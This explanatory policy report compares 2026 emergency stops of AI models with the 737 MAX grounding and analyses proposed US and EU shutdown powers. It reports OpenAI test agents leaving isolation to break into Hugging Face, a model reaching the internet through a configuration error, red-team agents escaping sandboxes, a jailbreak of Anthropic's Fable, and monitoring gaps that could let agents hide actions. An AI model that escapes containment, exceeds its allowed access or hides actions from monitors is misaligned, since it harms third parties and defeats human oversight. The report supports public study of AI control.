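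Each of these concerns needed a different remedy. Better filters on Fable would fix the jailbreak but do nothing about an unwanted user who already had Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details, so the company could not easily tell which problem it had to solve.

The public evidence about the jailbreak favors Anthropic. The company said in its statement that the demonstration it had seen uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models did find the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Lutnick could not have switched off. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

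Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Freifeld (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and considered the evidence sufficient, but did not publish it. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, wrote that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Another official said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released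 Fable anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

Some observers saw the order as a punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. An official, however, told Axios that only Anthropic received a letter because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That makes sense if the worry was about Mythos itself, but it is a poor explanation if the order was a response to the jailbreak, which had produced only results that weaker models could match.

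### The return from July 1

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. On June 18, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem.

The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, according to the US official quoted by Axios. Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stops harmless programming requests more often, and the system passes these to Opus 4.8 instead.

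Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, though CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong and still wanted more.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable came back to users worldwide on July 1, first on Anthropic's own services and later on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on procedures for future models, DW reported. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances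 changed or the company broke its commitments.

The administration needed more agreement to end the suspension than to begin it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review preceded the order and that the law did not require one. The models became available again only after several agency heads approved the changes. The FAA reopened the airspace in much the same way in 2001.

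### Compared with a type grounding

The suspension resembles the grounding of a single aircraft type because it removed particular models and left the rest running. The table compares it with the US grounding of the 737 MAX. The decision time for Fable runs from Amazon's warning, which Axios dates to Thursday night, to Lutnick's letter the next afternoon.

| | 737 MAX in the United States | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
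|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | A second fatal crash | A report of a jailbreak, with no known victim |
| Decision time | 85 hours | Less than a day |
| Completion time | At most one flight | About 4.6 hours |
| Manufacturer's position | Boeing defended the aircraft until the day before | Anthropic objected throughout |
| Time out of service | 616 days | Between 18 and 19 days |

The government decided quickly even though, according to Quartz (2026), Trump personally authorized the restriction. On September 11, Sliney saved time by not waiting for his superiors. In June 2026, senior officials heard of the problem first because the head of one of the world's largest companies had told a cabinet secretary directly. An unknown researcher with the same finding might have waited weeks for a reply.

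Officials also acted on much weaker evidence than the FAA wanted in 2019 before grounding the 737 MAX. No one had reported any harm from the jailbreak. The European aviation agency grounded the MAX without proof of a common fault, but it was responding to two crashes.

Fable was easier to shut down because it was only three days old. Few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, and those that had could go back to Opus 4.8. Similarly, airlines could easily do without the MAX in 2019 because the fleet was small. Officials would have found it harder to order the shutdown of a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years, and the order might have done serious damage.

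The suspension also reached further than the grounding of an aircraft type can. Dozens of countries had to ban the MAX separately, but a single letter to Anthropic removed Fable everywhere, including in allied countries whose governments had no say. This was possible only because Anthropic had never published Fable's weights.

### The attack on Hugging Face

No government ordered OpenAI to stop anything in July. From July 11 to 13, AI agents the company was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

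The attack had been over for a week by then. Even a switch that stopped every agent instantly would not have helped on July 20, because nobody at OpenAI had known there was a reason to use it. On September 11, by contrast, the Command Center learned of the first hijacking within minutes.

A gap in OpenAI's monitoring was probably part of the cause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every test and training run in which models used tools.

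Once OpenAI knew, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then examined each remaining project to decide whether it could safely resume. As of August 18, a significant number were still waiting.

OpenAI had stopped an internal system before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited use by OpenAI's staff, in ways that tests run before staff got access had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Staff could watch what the model did, which presumably made the failures easier to notice.

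### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to clear the alarm or pause the activity. If the alert itself takes the full 30 minutes, the pause comes about an hour after detection. Fortune (2026) describes the same procedure.

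Under the rule, staff know in advance what to do when they are unsure, and false alarms need not waste much time. Suppose the system pages staff once a day about a particular run, they fail to clear one alarm in ten, and each pause lasts four hours. The run then loses four hours every ten days, or less than 2 percent of its time. Monitoring the models probably uses more computing power than these pauses waste. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not charge customers for it.

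The rule still depends on the monitor noticing the danger. Fortune, citing research by Anthropic and others, points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

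The rule applies when models at or above the level of one called Sol use tools in training or tests. After OpenAI decided on August 7 that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The rule is OpenAI's own procedure, so the company can change or suspend it.

### Pauses in training

The Hugging Face attack and the concerns about Astra also led OpenAI to slow its training. On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that score well. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring.

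The pause was narrower than the grounding of an entire aircraft type. Smaller training runs continued, partly to check the new safeguards, and OpenAI moved safety research to its more secure systems first. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Anthropic said in the week of OpenAI's announcement that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Some of that work may already have been on hold when Anthropic made the earlier statement. The two statements are compatible if the company meant its overall pace, but outsiders who relied on the first could not have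 known about any pause.

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Press Trust of India dated the incident to September 20. On October 1, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models, which it said was 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause must therefore also have begun on about September 20, so OpenAI apparently noticed the problem and stopped training within a day.

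Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also have let agents hide their activity from its monitors. This is only partly reassuring, because the company was again testing its own defenses, and a more capable model might find a route that these agents missed.

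OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. Outsiders depend on the company to tell them when a training pause starts and ends, because there is no public tracker for training like the flight-tracking websites that showed the MAX fleet stop in March 2019.

### Where the time went

The table divides the three emergency stops into stages. It leaves out the August pause because OpenAI has not said exactly when it began.

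| Stop | Noticing the problem | Deciding to stop | Switching off | Time until return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At most 2 days after release | Less than a day | About 4.6 hours | 18 to 19 days |
| OpenAI's research after the Hugging Face attack | 7 days after the attack ended | "Immediately", according to OpenAI | Not disclosed | Different for each project |
| OpenAI's training in September | Apparently the same day | Apparently the same day | Apparently the same day | 11 days |

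In the shutdowns for which times are known, switching off the AI was never the slowest stage. Even in June, the four and a half hours Anthropic took included the time it needed to understand the letter. If the company had agreed to the government's demand at 1 p.m. and met the 90-minute deadline, Fable would have gone offline seven and a half hours earlier.

In July, noticing the incident took the longest by far, and that case may be more typical of OpenAI's record than the September one. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face attack, and by October 23 it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of them may have heard soon after an incident, but because the review covers past activity, OpenAI probably missed many of these incidents while it could still have stopped them.

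## Who has the legal power to order an AI shutdown

As of early December 2026, no US statute lets an official shut down an AI model because it is dangerous. The FAA has long had such powers over aircraft through emergency grounding orders and ground stops.

For AI, officials have used export control law, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did against Anthropic in June, but it is a poor tool for an emergency. Lutnick's order became a full shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company that had verified its customers' citizenship could comply with the same order by cutting off foreign users and leaving the model running for everyone else. Its American staff could also keep using the model and training the next one. The president can block transactions in a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that law requires a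 threat that comes substantially from abroad.

President Trump's formal policy relied on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, which he set up by executive order in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick's letter to Anthropic followed ten days later. The think tank argues that the letter and the administration's other steps amount to a de facto licensing regime. Informal pressure can work faster than a statute when the company agrees, but Anthropic refused, so officials had to find a law they could use.

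### The two bills of July 23

On July 23, 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would each create an explicit power to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* is broader, covering safety plans, audits and incident reports as well as emergency orders, which are in section 8.

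Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no harm and occur when a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability or action from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Nothing that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts.

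The Secretary could then order any action proportionate to the incident, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down. The company would have to save the model's weights and records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check the company's compliance, by inspection if necessary.

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act before anything had gone wrong if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behavior by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

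A full written finding takes time, so the Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger were too imminent.

The table sets both bills beside the order that grounded the 737 MAX in 2019.

| | FAA emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
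|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Head of the FAA | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An air safety emergency | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Training | – | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Internal use | – | Unclear | Covered |
| Duration | Until the FAA lifts it | No limit stated | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time |
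| Appeal | Federal appeals court, within 60 days | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing at the department; federal court only after a final order |
| Maximum penalty | $1,466 per flight for a pilot; loss of license | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; prison if willful |
| Working off switch | Not needed | Required | Not required |

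Under the Kill Switch Act, an order "may include" stopping a model's responses, cutting off users and shutting the model down. The Act doesn't mention training, but a Secretary might argue that "may include" leaves room for pausing a training run as a proportionate action. The Act applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems they offer to others, and it is unclear whether it covers an unreleased model that such a company uses internally. A laboratory that kept its most capable model to itself would fall outside the Act.

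The bills also use different thresholds to decide which models they cover. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, while the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the Kill Switch Act's threshold will rise in terms of operations unless the department adjusts it.

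An order under section 8 would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly takes part with it in what the order forbids. That presumably includes the cloud companies that serve its models, so one order could replace several. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. It would probably not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy, because that person is not acting with the developer.

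A Kill Switch order has no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. A FRONTIER order must state those conditions, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. But no court could review a provisional order before a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's models were suspended for less than three weeks in June, and the Secretary could have ordered that entire suspension provisionally, without having to defend it in court against anything but a constitutional challenge.

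The fines are small for companies of this size. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $20 million fine is about 15 percent of one day's revenue. If it badly wanted to keep a model running, it could pay. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms of up to ten years are a stronger deterrent. Neither bill creates a developer's license that officials could revoke, as the FAA can revoke an airline's.

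Only the Kill Switch Act requires companies to keep a working off switch, with fines of up to $2 million a day for violations. But it excuses any violation that results from a technical defect, as long as the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. If a software bug made the switch fail during an emergency, the company could avoid a fine by repairing it a month later.

### The July incident under both triggers

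If the Kill Switch Act had been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the first dispute would have been over the testing exemption. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the breach happened while OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities, so the company could argue that the whole episode was exempt. The Secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left when they attacked a real company. The Secretary's reading makes more sense, but OpenAI would still have an argument because the bill does not define "other structured testing".

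The Secretary would then need the attack to count as one of the four kinds of incident. It is not known to have killed anyone or caused close to $100 million in damage. Loss of control fits best, because the bill's examples include a system that alters safety restrictions without permission. But the definition also requires an unintended goal, and the agents may have been pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". If he is right, the agents used unauthorized methods to pursue an authorized goal, and the bill's wording doesn't make clear whether that counts as loss of control.

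Even on the broadest reading, the order would have come late, because a company has 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, so it could have waited until August 4 to report it, 22 days after the attack ended.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers internal use and has no general exemption for testing, so it would have applied to the test. The agents had also carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight. The scale of harm would have been harder to establish, because the Secretary would have had to find a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, if the work continued. Agents that can break into one company might next disable a hospital network, but the bill does not say how likely such a disaster must be. The FAA engineer who analyzed the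 737 MAX in March 2019 could at least compare the estimated risk with a limit in the agency's guidelines.

OpenAI had also paused the relevant work once it knew what had happened. To keep that work stopped, a Secretary would have had to show that restarting it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Section 8 might still have helped, because an order can allow an activity on the condition that specified safeguards are in place. The government could have set the conditions for the restart, but OpenAI set them itself.

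The FRONTIER Act is also meant to get warnings to officials sooner. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Assessors could act faster, but that limit is only 13 hours shorter than the time the FAA took to decide to ground the MAX.

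### Newer proposals and their chances

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. Progress then slowed, and in early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

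Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which originally would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

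Two other proposals appeared around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Leading sponsors | How it would stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Order after an incident | Introduced in the House, not passed |
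| Original FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Emergency order on imminent risk | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Government can block dangerous models | Released without Obernolte's formal support |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Emergency halting orders; can also block releases | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |

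The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way controllers hold an airliner on the ground. Officials who must approve a release can prevent it by withholding approval, without proving an emergency. But this does not help with a model that is already in use, and officials can approve an unsafe model, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after it became law. Hashim and colleagues criticize the bill's 18-month delay for most other measures. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a problem before the company reported it.

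Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. They will still lack the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. A law creating a shutdown power therefore needs Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

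Some Republicans appear open to giving the government power to block unsafe AI releases. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and fellow Republican Ted Cruz were negotiating such a power with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, under which companies could challenge a block in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that they had published no text. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made his own proposal for a blocking power on November 30, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

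### Objections to a legal off switch

Thierer thinks officials are far more likely to misuse the Kill Switch Act, or cause new problems with it, than to use it to stop a cyber intrusion in time. He especially worries about giving the government control over an information technology. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because it might have threatened speech and created a single point of failure.

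One clause of the Kill Switch Act supports his concern about speech. It would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order such suspensions. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the company would have to obey it during an appeal.

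Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Lieu's argument that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June order is a good example of that need. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would have had to determine that a specific kind of incident had occurred and report to Congress. But the Act would not change export control law, so an official could still use that law when no covered incident had occurred.

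The original FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only way for any federal officer, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order based on such a risk. An official could avoid this limit by giving a different reason for the order. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his June letter, so he could have argued that section 8 did not apply.

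Thierer also expects companies to do only what the rules demand, which would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety". The Kill Switch Act gives some grounds for this concern, because it requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but does not itself require drills like those of the stock exchanges. The Secretary could add a testing requirement when writing the detailed rules, and probably should.

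The bill text posted by Lieu's office is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and PYMNTS notes that the sponsors also pointed to the events of June 12. These dates are evidence against the concern, reported by Reason, that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

The complaint about unclear triggers is harder to answer. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The bills name the official who decides but are much vaguer about when, as the July incident shows. The Kill Switch Act's trigger is also very broad in places. If a coding assistant hid a failed test from a monitoring program, that would literally count as concealing an action from a monitor, but few people would want to shut down a model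 for it.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that stopping a model could also hurt businesses that rely on it. The sponsors propose a graduated response, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes as an ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. The Secretary would also have to consider, though not necessarily adopt, measures such as moving users to a backup system or an earlier model. Section 8 lets the Secretary limit an order to particular users or purposes, so a hospital could keep access while everyone else lost it.

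Thierer's last objection is that American law does not bind Chinese developers, who could gain while American companies comply. This seems a minor drawback if an order stops one model briefly. It matters more if orders last for months, which a Kill Switch order could do because it has no end date.

### Whether another country could act first

As with the 737 MAX, foreign governments can act before the United States does on AI, at least for users in their own territory. Italy has blocked AI services twice.

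On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Its president issued the order alone under an urgency rule, and the board confirmed it afterward. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy notices and an age check. No other European country followed with a block, and the national authorities set up a joint task force instead.

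The Garante moved faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, it asked what the company did with Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered a block on January 30. But DeepSeek had already published its models' weights, so Italians could still run them on their own hardware or use them through other companies.

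Like Lutnick, the Garante relied on existing law, and neither order depended on whether the model was dangerous. Italy would now find it harder to act alone against OpenAI, because in 2024 the company made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's data protection authority takes the lead. Other national authorities can still impose urgent measures in their own countries, but for no more than three months.

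The European Commission has a power specific to AI. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum daily fine under the Kill Switch Act.

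The Commission's procedure allows more discussion than an FAA emergency order. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that exemption would probably have covered much of what OpenAI was doing in July.

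Foreign bans worked on the MAX because an airliner needs somewhere to land, but they would not stop a hosted AI model from running elsewhere. If the EU blocked an American model, the developer would lose its European customers, but its servers in the United States could still serve everyone else and its training runs could continue. The developer might choose to withdraw the model worldwide to avoid further bans, but the European Commission could not order an American data center to shut down.
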